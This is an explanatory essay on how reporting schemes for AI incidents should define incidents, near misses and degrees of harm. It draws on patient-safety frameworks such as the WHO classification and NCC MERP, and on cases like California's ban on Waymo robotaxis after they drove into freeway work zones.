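# Defining Reportable AI Incidents and Near Misses: Lessons from Patient Safety

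## What must be defined before incident reporting can work?

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that people who were not involved can act on them. Aviation authorities, hospitals and employers have done this for decades, and governments are now extending it to artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone designing such a scheme must decide which events count, who reports them, to whom, and what the recipient does next. People may still learn of an event that the scheme's definition excludes, but only by some other route.

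A case from California shows why the definition of an incident matters. On November 5, 2026, three driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) includes Waymo's statement that its construction zone encounters on that road involved no injuries or collisions. The California Department of Motor Vehicles concluded from the same encounters that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard", because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, and it barred the company from the state's freeways. The two positions do not conflict on any fact, so whether any incident occurred on Route 101 depends on whether the definition requires harm or only danger.

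The rules in force mostly follow the first reading. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, makes certain companies report crashes, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash as requiring a physical impact with actual or alleged property damage, injury or death. Cars that drive in among road workers without touching anything do not meet that definition. NHTSA considered requests to change its reporting rules but kept them as they were, giving as one reason that reports of near misses would add to the industry's burden. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) covers collisions, immobilised vehicles, certain system failures and miles travelled for cars in regular service, but not entering a closure. A company must also pass on a police notice of an apparent traffic violation within 72 hours,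 or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority, but only if an officer was there to see the violation and write the notice.

Manufacturers have a separate duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects, and the construction zone problem was publicly known by November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) connects the DMV's order to similar entries on May 18 and links to coverage of a recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June. But a defect report covers a fault in the product, not each time the fault appears. Regulators rely a good deal on luck to learn about individual occurrences. The day after the Route 101 entries, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and this became widely known because somebody filmed it.

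### The parts of a reporting regime

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists four things that a reporting system must specify: which events it covers, what information each report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The system should also specify how the reports will be used. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) warned that collecting reports without analysing them can be worse than useless, because the people who file them come to see reporting as a waste of time.

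There are three main channels, and they differ on nearly every one of these points. The most familiar is mandatory reporting to a regulator, as under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order binds only the manufacturers and operators it names. They must report a crash if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious enough. For driverless cars, a company must report within five days of learning of a crash that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Many lesser crashes with property damage go into a monthly report. A company must file even if it has not verified the facts or disputes them. NHTSA publishes the data without personal or confidential business information, decides which crashes to investigate, and can act against unsafe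 vehicles if it finds a defect.

Voluntary confidential reporting works on the opposite principle, that people will describe their own mistakes if nobody can use the description against them. The model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976 under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots were reluctant to report to their regulator, so NASA took over running the system while the FAA continued to fund it. Individuals file the reports, and staff ask them follow-up questions before removing their identities. According to the Institute of Medicine, the system was receiving more than 30,000 reports a year in the late 1990s on a budget of about $2 million, and it could alert the whole industry after a single serious report. It has no enforcement powers and deliberately does not recommend solutions, so that reporters see it as neutral. The drawback of this neutrality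 is that reported hazards can persist. The system had warned about confusion over aircraft call signs for 23 years without anyone finding a permanent fix.

Public databases do not oblige anyone to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three that cover AI. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), scans reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also take submissions from the public. Anyone can consult these databases, and they can include events that a company would never have volunteered. But their operators have no right to a company's logs, and coverage is weakest for events that make poor news stories. The filmed Waymo car is a natural entry, but a construction closure that nobody filmed, in a state that took no action,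 probably is not.

Discussions of AI tend to overlook another arrangement, used for workplace safety in the United States. Most employers with 11 or more staff must keep a standard log of injuries and illnesses on their own premises. They do not routinely send it to anyone, but inspectors can demand to see it, and the government surveys a sample of firms to estimate injury rates. The regulator can therefore get the records it needs without having to process all of them.

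### Four kinds of event

Most disagreements about what to report concern events that did no damage, and it helps to distinguish the types of these events. A restaurant kitchen, for instance, might keep peanut oil and olive oil in identical unlabelled bottles.

- The bottles on the shelf are a *reportable circumstance*: a situation with significant potential for harm in which nothing has yet gone wrong. In writing about AI the OECD's closest term is "hazard".
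- A cook uses peanut oil in a dish for a customer with a peanut allergy, and the waiter notices before it leaves the kitchen. This is a *near miss*, in the sense of an incident that did not reach the person at risk.
- The customer eats the dish and, by good fortune, does not react. This is a *no-harm incident*.
- The customer eats the dish and goes to hospital. This is a *harmful incident*, which health care also calls an adverse event.

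These terms follow World Health Organization (WHO) usage, and the WHO's exact wording matters for harder cases. Other sources define the terms differently. The Institute of Medicine, for instance, uses "near miss" for any error that caused no harm, so the case of the customer who ate the dish and felt fine would count.

The cause is the same in all four versions, so someone trying to prevent the next hospital visit would learn about as much from the waiter's discovery as from the ambulance, while someone deciding whether to fine the restaurant would look mainly at the ambulance. In the Waymo case, nobody alleges a harmful incident on Route 101. The disagreement is over whether a regulator should want reports of events that fall short of a harmful incident.

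### Accountability and learning

The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) lists five functions that a reporting system can serve: public accountability, a response to the patients and families involved, a route for alerts, a barometer of risk, and a foundation for learning. It adds that these functions are not always compatible. The conflict between accountability and learning matters most for setting a reporting threshold.

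An accountability system is meant to hold someone responsible for serious failures. Each report may lead to an investigation or a fine, so reportable events need to be grave, fairly few and hard to dispute. Deaths and serious injuries fit these criteria well. The Institute of Medicine noted that existing mandatory systems generally asked for reports of all serious adverse events because these are "easy to identify and hard to conceal", and left the question of which ones resulted from error to later analysis.

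A learning system needs nearly the reverse. It benefits from reports of frequent small events, which expose a weakness before it injures anyone, and from frank accounts of how they happened. But a near miss is very easy to conceal, because often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. If a report can lead to punishment, that person is better off saying nothing, and the World Health Organization warns that fear of punishment makes staff less willing to report. So a regulator that lowers its threshold to include near misses, but keeps its power to penalise, is asking people to risk punishment by reporting events it would otherwise never have discovered.

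California's order against Waymo illustrates the difficulty. The DMV restricted the company because its vehicles had entered work zones, though Waymo says nobody was hurt. That seems a reasonable use of the DMV's powers, since the entries continued after earlier restrictions and corrective action. But other operators will have noticed that a company can lose freeway access for entering a work zone, so they now have less reason to report such entries voluntarily.

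In 2000, the Institute of Medicine proposed two kinds of reporting system, to be operated separately. In a nationwide mandatory system, state governments would collect standardised reports of adverse events that caused death or serious harm, first from hospitals and later from other providers. The public would see the results of the analyses, and the Institute's committee thought that providers' requests for confidentiality were inappropriate in this system. Errors that did less harm or none would go to voluntary systems, with legal protection so that the reports could not be used in lawsuits. The committee did not propose a national voluntary system on the aviation model, partly because several schemes for medication errors already existed and partly because of the cost. It also doubted that any single group would have the expertise to interpret reports from every branch of medicine.

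The committee had practical reasons for keeping the mandatory half narrow. Reports cost money to file and more to analyse, and when the committee interviewed 13 states that ran reporting programmes, it found that they did little analysis and that few looked for trends across reports. A legal duty to report also did not guarantee that reports would arrive. New York received about 20,000 a year, while Colorado received 17 in its first two years. The committee said that few if any of the state programmes had been rigorously evaluated, so its proposal should be treated as a considered but untested judgement about what might work.

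A more basic weakness of setting the threshold by outcome is that luck determines how identical mistakes are classified. In the restaurant, the same mix-up belongs to the mandatory or the voluntary system depending on how the customer's immune system reacts. The committee knew that harmless errors could be early warnings of serious ones, and it relied on the voluntary system to catch them. The design therefore fails if only the mandatory system is built. This is a concern for AI, where Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted near-miss system like those in mature high-risk industries.

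Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a mixture of mandatory and voluntary reporting, but in their version it would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The criteria would start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen as regulators learn. Starting narrow would keep reports consistent and prevent important ones from being lost among trivial ones. But until the criteria widened, there would be no obvious place to report a near miss that happened inside an AI company and that no user saw.

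### How far the comparison with health care holds

Health care is a useful guide because it has faced these choices for more than twenty years. It has an international vocabulary for incidents, researchers have compared staff reports with patients' records, and several health systems have changed their reporting thresholds and seen what followed. Reporting has often disappointed, and the World Health Organization describes how early optimism gave way to scepticism that reporting could make care safer on its own. Designers of AI schemes can learn from these failures as well.

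The comparison weakens because medicine usually has an identifiable patient and a written record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day, and when the man obtained his full records he found a summary by an AI tool called Annie. The summary recorded diabetes and probable heart disease at about the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and it placed the hospital in "Health City". An identifiable patient and his records were enough to reconstruct the error. Even so, a health service representative called it a "one-off case of human error", because a member of staff had spotted the mistake and then accidentally saved the wrong version. On that view, it was hardly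 an AI incident. The public heard about it because the man spoke to a journalist.

Much AI harm will not have a patient of this kind. If a hiring model slightly marks down one group of applicants, many people may miss out on an interview without having any reason to suspect it. Similarly, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* in The Next Web reports a watchdog's warning that errors in AI-written clinical notes may persist if the patient does not catch them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies that build and deploy a system may be unable to detect harm spread across many people, and detection then depends on reports from those affected.

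AI incidents are also harder to count, because a fault in a model can recur wherever the model runs, whereas a nurse who misreads a label makes one mistake with one patient. Sidhu and colleagues list whether repeated failures are one incident or many as an open problem. The Waymo entries could be one incident because there was one closure, three because there were three cars, or the latest part of a single failure going back at least to May. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, which removes double counting but does not group separate crashes that share a software fault.

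An incident count means little without a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which the incidents occurred. Hospitals can count admissions. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it cautions that its crash figures are therefore not adjusted for exposure. California does collect mileage. For a general-purpose chatbot, it is unclear whether the right measure would be users, conversations or completed tasks.

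AI may have an advantage over medicine because software can keep detailed logs of its own operation, as aircraft do and most hospital wards do not. But the evidence may be scattered among a model's developer, a cloud provider and the firm that built the application, and Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of operational incidents. Differences in logging also distort comparisons between companies. NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, simply because it knows about more of them.

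## How does patient safety classify incidents and grade harm?

The WHO's terms for kinds of incident come from a project to give health care a shared vocabulary, which it lacked in the early 2000s. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, cite one survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event", and a separate review that found 24 definitions of "error". People also used several names for one idea, such as "near miss" and "close call", and used "medical error" for honest mistakes, deliberate rule-breaking and organisational failures alike. Two hospitals that reported the same number of adverse events could therefore have counted different things.

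### How the WHO made its framework

The WHO's governing assembly called for global norms on patient safety in 2002, and work on a classification began in 2005. The drafting group included experts in patient safety, medicine, law, health informatics and classification theory, along with patient advocates. In one of three companion papers titled *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, Sherman, Castro and colleagues compare the task to the one William Farr faced in the 1830s. Farr, a statistician at the General Register Office of England and Wales, complained that each disease had three or four names and that each name applied to as many diseases. His campaign for a uniform list eventually led to the International Classification of Diseases. The drafting group decided early that the problem lay more in the concepts than in the words, so it defined each concept and then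 chose a "preferred term" for it.

The group tested its draft with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire, the organisers revise the draft, and the experts judge the new version. Thomson, Lewalle and colleagues (2009), in the *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* paper on the survey, report that 253 people answered the first round and 30% of them answered the second. In the first round, 14% thought that at least one class was missing, although most of these people wanted an extra concept inside an existing class. The second round went better, but the group made further significant changes afterwards. The "over 250 international experts" whom Sherman and colleagues mention therefore judged the first draft. About 76 of them also judged the revised draft, and the survey did not cover the final version.

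Later drafts went to a panel of specialists, who prompted the group to add two concepts to its list of 46, and to speakers of French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, who checked that the definitions made sense in their languages. The finished framework has ten classes containing about 600 concepts, but the group had fully defined only 48. The group deliberately left out some familiar words, including "negligence", because its meaning varies between jurisdictions, and "accident", because in aviation it specifically means the loss of an aircraft hull.

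### The ten classes

WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) divides information about an incident into ten classes, most of which follow the order of events. Several of Runciman and colleagues' examples involve breathing equipment and can be combined into a single case, in which a ventilator patient's breathing tube comes loose.

The class of *contributing factors and hazards* covers anything that contributed to the incident or made it more likely. These might include a badly planned staff rota, or a disconnection alarm that has no battery and gives no warning when its power fails. The *incident type* is what went wrong, in this case a problem with medical equipment, chosen from a list of 13 types that also includes medication, blood products, documentation and patient accidents. Two descriptive classes give context. *Patient characteristics*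 include age and diagnosis, and *incident characteristics* include the time, the place and who reported it.

*Detection* is how the incident came to light, perhaps through an alarm or a change in the patient's condition. *Mitigating factors* stop or limit the harm, such as a nurse reconnecting the tube. *Patient outcomes* include the type and degree of harm and any social or economic effects, while *organisational outcomes* include extra costs, bad publicity and legal trouble. *Ameliorating actions* try to make up for the harm, for instance by treating an injury, apologising to the patient or debriefing staff. *Actions taken to reduce risk* aim to prevent a repeat. The hospital might modify the alarm so that it sounds when its power fails, or add a capnograph, a device that can warn staff if there is no carbon dioxide in the air the patient breathes out.

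Sherman and colleagues match these classes to the stages of prevention in public health. Primary prevention deals with contributing factors, secondary prevention covers detection and mitigation, and tertiary prevention covers ameliorating actions. The secondary stage matters most for near misses. Runciman and colleagues argue that information about how staff make "saves" can improve equipment and training, but a form that covers only the cause and the injury has no place to record it.

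In practice, the same occurrence can be an incident or a contributing factor, depending on the outcome. WHO gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, who slips on the way to the bathroom at night. If the fall does no discernible harm, it is a no-harm incident of the type "patient accident". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the incident type is more likely to be "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. A hospital that followed this example and counted only incident types would leave some of its worst falls out of its total for falls. WHO leaves each reporting system to set its own rules for choosing a principal type.

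An incident can also have several types. Runciman and colleagues describe an infusion pump that somebody sets up wrongly, so that it delivers an overdose of sedative and the patient stops breathing. They assign this case to both "medication" and "equipment", so anyone searching for either problem will find it. However, assigning multiple types makes the totals for each type add up to more than the number of incidents.

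### What counts as an incident

WHO defines an incident as anything that caused a patient "unnecessary harm" or could have done so. This includes abuse and deliberate breaches of procedure as well as errors. The word "unnecessary" excludes the harm that treatment often requires, such as a surgeon cutting open a patient's abdomen to operate. Rules for AI will need a similar qualifier, because a system can work properly and still do things that people experience as harm, such as turning down a loan application from somebody who could not have repaid it.

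WHO illustrates the types of incident with a unit of blood connected to the wrong patient's drip. If staff detect the error before the infusion starts, the incident is a near miss, though organisations disagree about exactly where a near miss ends. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the blood is incompatible and the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. WHO's examples of a reportable circumstance are a busy intensive care unit that remains grossly understaffed for an entire shift, and a defibrillator that staff take to an emergency and find broken, although nobody needs it.

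These definitions are not quite consistent, because the World Health Organization (WHO) lists the reportable circumstance as a type of incident but defines it as a situation in which "no incident occurred". WHO's 2020 guidance does not resolve this, since its diagram of incident types omits the reportable circumstance while its glossary defines "incident" broadly enough to include hazards. The guidance also narrows "adverse event", which in 2009 meant any harmful incident, to preventable harm, and uses "adverse reaction" for unpreventable harm that followed correct treatment. A law that borrows "adverse event" from WHO therefore needs to specify which version it means, because under the narrower one somebody must decide whether the harm was preventable before the event counts.

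NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* uses its own definition of an incident, which covers anything "unexpected or unintended" that harmed or could have harmed someone receiving care. Near misses and deaths come under the same event type. A fall counts even if a review finds no lapse in care, and a fault in an AI tool counts if it affects or could affect clinical decisions or the delivery of care. Under this definition, the London man's false diagnosis of diabetes would be an incident, whether the AI tool or a member of staff made the last mistake. NHS England gives a fairly similar example of a prevented incident, in which a patient is invited to the wrong procedure and queries the invitation before attending.

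### What became of the framework

WHO did not finish the classification. The 2009 report described the framework as "not yet a complete classification", and WHO's page for *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) describes it as an information model that "is not a classification".

The difference matters for counting. In a good classification the categories do not overlap and every case has a place, so two people with the same report should file it the same way. *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety* (Mitchell and Faris, 2018) adapted the framework to Australian coroners' cases of death after medical or surgical complications. Mitchell and Faris found that the framework's categories overlapped and left gaps, that items lacked definitions, and that the hierarchy was unclear. They defined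 each item they used and arranged incident types and contributing factors in three levels. Their version lets a coder enter up to four incidents and four contributing factors for each death, and it assigns each coder a number so that researchers can check whether different coders agree.

The World Health Organization gives three reasons why few reporting systems adopted the framework. Many systems were already well established by 2009, the framework served wider purposes than incident reporting, and not many people had heard of it. Sherman and colleagues had anticipated the first problem, warning that users might not think it worthwhile to change existing systems. However, the latest revision of the International Classification of Diseases, ICD-11, uses a model based on the framework to record patient safety events and near misses. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence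 Era*, a review of 36 studies, also grouped its results under the WHO's incident types.

In 2011 the WHO began developing the much smaller Minimal Information Model for Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems, which sets out the least that a report should contain. The basic version has eight categories: patient information (age and sex), time, location, agents involved, incident type, outcome, resulting action and the reporter's role. The advanced version has ten because it replaces "agents involved" with separate entries for causes, contributing factors and mitigating factors. Both versions also have a free-text part.

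The evidence of national uptake is modest. A joint project with the European Union reviewed 407 reports in 25 formats from ten European countries and found that seven of the countries complied fully with the model's categories, though possibly only because their forms already collected much the same information. It also found that the "learning" component of these reporting systems was of very limited use. Only four countries took part in a later evaluation across four other WHO regions. All four complied with the basic version, but resistance to change was the main obstacle to implementing the model.

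An earlier comparison of reports from Belgium, Canada, Denmark and Japan is more instructive for AI. The broad categories were fairly consistent between countries, but the details varied greatly with each system's purpose and resources. A short list of shared fields therefore looks like a more realistic goal than a complete taxonomy, though it would leave open the hardest part, which is how to categorize causes. The World Health Organization thinks those categories still need work.

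In the United States, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes standard definitions and reporting forms called the Common Formats. Hospitals and other providers can use them to report in confidence to patient safety organisations, which analyse the reports. AHRQ began by making an inventory of existing reporting systems, and it supplies technical specifications for software developers (AHRQ, 2024). Federal law requires patient safety organisations to collect information in a standardised way where practical, and they can comply by certifying that they use the Common Formats. According to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards*, the national database had received more than 3.7 million hospital records in this form by the end of 2025. AHRQ requests less information in the current hospital version than in the previous one, to reduce the burden of reporting.

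AHRQ has aligned its Common Formats with the WHO's concepts as far as practicable, but the two bodies still define "incident" differently. In the Common Formats, an incident is an event that reached the patient, whether or not it caused harm. Near misses and "unsafe conditions" are separate categories. The WHO's definition includes near misses, so WHO-style incident totals count events that American totals leave out.

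### Four ways to grade harm

The WHO's *degree of harm* has five levels. "None" means the patient has no symptoms and needs no treatment. Harm is mild if the symptoms are mild, any loss of function is small or short-lived, and the patient needs little more than observation or minor treatment. It is moderate if the patient needs a further operation or other treatment, stays longer in hospital, or suffers permanent or long-term harm. It is severe if the patient needs a life-saving or major intervention, has a shorter life expectancy, or suffers major permanent harm. The top level, death, applies if the incident caused the death or brought it forward, on the balance of probabilities.

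An older scale, created in 1996 by the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), covers only medication errors and has nine categories, A to I. In the current version (NCC MERP, 2022), category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that did not reach the patient. Errors that reached the patient without causing harm are in C, or in D if staff had to monitor the patient to confirm there was no harm or intervene to prevent it. The remaining categories cover temporary harm that needed intervention (E) or hospital care (F), permanent harm (G), harm that needed treatment to sustain life (H), and death (I).

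AHRQ's harm scale uses level names close to the WHO's. MHA Keystone PSO's *MHA Keystone Patient Safety Organization Dashboard* (2026), for example, sorts events into no harm, mild, moderate, severe and death. But the criteria for the levels can be quite different from the WHO's. On the form in the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, which has the same mild, moderate and severe levels, reporters judge how much the event will impair the patient's future functional ability, after accounting for the likely effects of treatment. Injury that leads only to extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay is mild. A reporter who cannot decide between two levels should choose the more serious.

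England has the most detailed definitions of the four. Since replacing its old national system, it has graded physical and psychological harm separately. Physical harm is low only if the patient meets every condition on a list, including no need for further health care beyond a single visit. It is severe if any of several conditions applies, such as permanent harm, an immediate life-saving intervention, more than two weeks of extra inpatient care or more than six months of further treatment. Moderate harm lies between the two. The psychological scale depends on how long the distress lasts, how much treatment it requires and how far it disrupts normal life, again with a dividing line at six months. Staff do not need to make a formal diagnosis, and NHS England advises them to discuss the grade with the patient where practical.

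### The same overdose on each scale

The infusion pump case from Runciman and colleagues, with a few invented details, makes a good test. Suppose the patient stops breathing after the sedative overdose, and the team intubates and ventilates her. She spends two extra days in hospital and makes a full physical recovery, but she has nightmares and needs eight weeks of counselling.

| Scale | Levels | What mainly decides the level | Where a near miss goes | Grade for the overdose |
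|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO degree of harm | None, mild, moderate, severe, death | Symptoms, duration, loss of function, treatment | None | Severe |
| NCC MERP index | A to I | How far the error got, then duration and treatment | B | H |
| AHRQ levels, in the wording of the Oregon Patient Safety Commission | No harm, mild, moderate, severe, death | Expected loss of function after treatment | A separate category of event | Mild |
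| NHS England, physical | None, low, moderate, severe, fatal | Treatment, duration, independence, life expectancy | No physical harm | Severe |
| NHS England, psychological | None, low, moderate, severe | Length of distress and treatment, effect on daily life | No psychological harm | Moderate |

The harm is "mild" on the American form, which covers only bodily injury, because the patient will have no lasting physical impairment. It gets a high grade on the other physical scales because she needed a ventilator to survive. Both grades are reasonable for different purposes. An engineer deciding how urgently to fix the pump needs to know that it nearly killed someone, while a researcher estimating how much disability hospitals cause needs to know that this incident caused none.

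The scales also disagree if the pump instead damages a nerve and leaves the patient with slight permanent weakness in one finger. England grades this as severe because it counts any permanent harm as severe. On the WHO's scale it is moderate because the harm is permanent but not major. NCC MERP puts it in category G, one step below the category for the patient who needed a ventilator and recovered completely. On Oregon's form it could be mild or moderate, depending on how much the patient relies on that finger.

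These differences arise because the scales combine several measurements into one. WHO accepts that recording the nature, severity and duration of harm separately would be desirable, but notes that people naturally combine them when assigning a grade. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams et al., 2018) reviewed 21 ways of classifying severity. Eleven used the duration of symptoms, 11 used their severity and 14 used the level of intervention required. These add up to 36, so at least eight of the schemes must have combined two or more measures. Few took account of psychological stress or the ill effects of being in hospital.

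Treatment is an imperfect measure of harm because, although it is recorded, it also reflects how cautious the staff were. NHS England has had to clarify that routine observations after a fall do not by themselves make the fall harmful. A clinical measure of the injury does not translate directly into a harm grade either. According to NHS England, a pressure ulcer that heals after three months of extra care is moderate harm, but the same ulcer on a heel is severe harm if it is likely to affect the patient's mobility after it heals.

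All four scales grade what happened to one patient, which leaves two gaps that matter for AI. The first is that the grade doesn't reflect how many people were harmed. England's system accepts details for up to ten people affected by an incident. If there are more, the reporter need only enter the patient with the most serious harm, and can describe the rest in free text. An error that slightly harmed 5,000 people would therefore get the same grade as one that slightly harmed 11.

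The other gap is potential severity. NHS England tells staff to grade actual harm and not to speculate about what might have happened, so a near miss with incompatible blood gets the same grade as a near miss with a vitamin tablet. The NCC MERP index puts both in category B. England makes a partial exception when no patient was involved, as when the oxygen supply fails in an empty ward. The form then includes a question about whether there is an imminent risk of severe harm or death within two weeks. NHS England acknowledges that the answers are speculative, but uses them to decide which risks need national review. Cooper and colleagues included near misses and uncertain outcomes in their scheme for primary care.

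### Whether raters agree

A harm scale is of limited use if two people give the same case different grades. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* tested two versions of the AHRQ scale on nine scenarios. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score in three of the nine scenarios. More experienced raters reached 0.58 on the newer version, which is still only moderate agreement.

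Rewording the scale mostly changed which categories users confused. Users of the older version had trouble telling "temporary harm" from "injury limited to additional treatment", while users of the newer version had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. In another test of the AHRQ definitions, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia, Johnston and colleagues (2015) found relatively poor agreement among nurses who graded several error scenarios.

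Raters in these studies worked from written descriptions, whereas a hospital report usually comes from somebody who knows the patient. AHRQ considers this difference important and uses another harm scale when reviewers look for harm in old medical records. According to the National Quality Forum (2019), which advised on the formats, AHRQ does so because, in event reporting, someone with direct knowledge of the incident grades the harm. But direct knowledge does not make a vague boundary clearer, and the person who knows most about an incident may have a reason to play it down.

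Disagreement over the middle grades of a scale has practical consequences if a legal duty starts there. In England, a grade of moderate or above, whether for physical or psychological harm, triggers the Duty of Candour, the obligation to be open with patients when their care has caused harm. England's fixed limits of two weeks and six months may help staff agree more often than the American raters did. Still, national reviewers do not correct grades that look wrong, but they can raise concerns about data quality, and the reporter can amend the record later.

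The psychological scale is the weakest part of the harm grading. NHS England defines low psychological harm as meeting any one of three conditions, one of which is distress that needs no treatment beyond a single visit. A patient who never sought treatment but could not live independently for a year would therefore fit the definitions of both low and severe harm. In a passage reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, NHS England reports low confidence in the psychological grades while users get used to the scale, and it leaves them out of the published report. A moderate psychological grade is still enough to trigger the Duty of Candour.

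## Where does a near miss begin and end?

To place an event on a harm scale, people must first decide whether it was an incident and whether it reached anyone, and those who work in patient safety disagree about both. For *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, Woodier (2023) interviewed safety leads across the English health service. One of them, at an acute hospital, had stopped teaching staff about near misses because someone in the audience always insisted that the example was an incident. England's national system did not count near misses separately from no-harm incidents, so Woodier could find no public figure for how many near misses staff report. Sidhu and colleagues include where to draw the line between an incident and a near miss among the open problems for AI.

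A near miss begins when an existing danger leads to something going wrong, and it ends when the event has gone too far to count as a miss. Most of the disagreement is about where it ends.

### Three places to draw the line

The WHO, like AHRQ, counts an event as a near miss only if it does not reach the patient. In the example of the blood connected to the wrong patient's drip, the event stops being a near miss as soon as any blood enters the vein.

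The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) draws the line at harm. It defines a near miss as an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not, "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". This definition covers both what the WHO calls near misses and what it calls no-harm incidents, such as a mistaken transfusion that happens to be compatible. Because it includes mitigation, it also covers an overdose that a doctor reverses before it does any damage.

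Other papers draw the line in more unusual places. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, based on interviews with nine South Korean nurses, describes near misses as errors that reach a patient but cause no harm. Read literally, that excludes the unit of blood that staff caught in time. *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* requires only that somebody intercept the problem before it causes permanent injury. It gives the example of a temporary deterioration in breathing, which the WHO would call a harmful incident.

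Woodier collected 63 general definitions from the health care literature. Of these, 39 allowed the event to reach the patient, 48 mentioned an intervention, and six allowed some harm. Woodier also writes that most definitions concern events that had not reached a patient, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 39. Practitioners seem to agree with each other more than authors do. In a 2009 poll of 3,800 people by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 88% understood a near miss as an event that had not reached the patient.

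A third approach looks at how the event stopped. Tjerk van der Schaaf, who studied near-miss reporting in the chemical industry, published what became known as the Eindhoven model in 1992. It has four phases, which a blood transfusion can illustrate:

1. An *initial failure* starts the process. It may be human, technical or organisational, such as a laboratory putting the wrong label on a unit of blood.
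2. This creates a *dangerous situation*, a period of raised risk without consequences so far. The mislabelled unit is now on the ward.
3. The *defences* are the official barriers, such as a compulsory double-check. If they work, the system returns to normal and there is no near miss. Here they are inadequate, and both checkers overlook the label.
4. In a *recovery*, somebody detects the problem, understands it and corrects it in time, outside the official barriers. A nurse remembers the patient's blood group and stops the transfusion.

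The event is a near miss because someone recovers the situation before it develops into an accident. The model excludes many events that the WHO includes, because the WHO's definition also covers cases in which an official check keeps the blood from reaching the patient.

To help define a near miss, Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2010), in *Defining near misses*, used incident reports and interviews from four units of two Dutch general hospitals to reconstruct how staff had handled 143 errors. The handling differed significantly between incidents that reached the patient and those that did not, because staff had detected the error and taken successful countermeasures in the incidents that did not. This difference held whether or not the incidents that reached patients harmed them.

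The result partly follows from how the categories are defined, since an error that staff successfully counter is unlikely to reach anybody. But it still counts against the Institute of Medicine's definition, which mixes accounts of successful rescues with accounts of errors that nobody stopped. Kessels-Habraken and colleagues proposed two alternative wordings and argued that the better choice might depend on the organisation.

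### Where a near miss begins

The lower boundary is hard to draw because of the WHO's reportable circumstance, a situation with significant potential for harm in which no incident has occurred. Runciman and colleagues count a "circumstance", meaning a situation or factor that may influence events or people, as an incident if it could have led to unnecessary harm. Any situation with significant potential for harm surely fits that description, so if the definitions are taken literally, nothing can be a reportable circumstance. Even the WHO's own example of the broken defibrillator meets the definition of an incident.

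This slip matters little in a glossary but would be serious in a law. If a law required every "incident" to be reported, the WHO's wording would make each grossly understaffed shift reportable. A court that relied on the WHO's examples instead would conclude that such shifts need not be reported.

Runciman and colleagues' account of mitigating factors suggests a way to fix this. These factors operate when the mechanism that could do damage is "already in train". If every incident requires such a mechanism to have started, the wrongly connected blood is a near miss, because the transfusion was under way. The defibrillator remains a reportable circumstance, because no patient's treatment yet depended on it. The simplest way to make this a rule is to delete "or circumstance" from the definition of an incident and keep dangerous situations as a separate category, much as AHRQ does with its "unsafe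 conditions". The Eindhoven model is less helpful, because an initial failure can be organisational, and chronic understaffing is arguably such a failure.

People differ on where a near miss begins. Woodier found that some count correcting an unsafe condition as a near miss, while others count only an event that stops just before it becomes an incident. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, calls the earlier events "close calls" and treats them as precursors to near misses. Woodier suggests that the right starting point may depend on how good an organisation already is at reporting. An organisation with a strong reporting culture may want to hear about every unsafe condition, but one that is new to reporting may do better with events that stopped at the last moment, because they are easier to recognise.

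### Design, vigilance and luck

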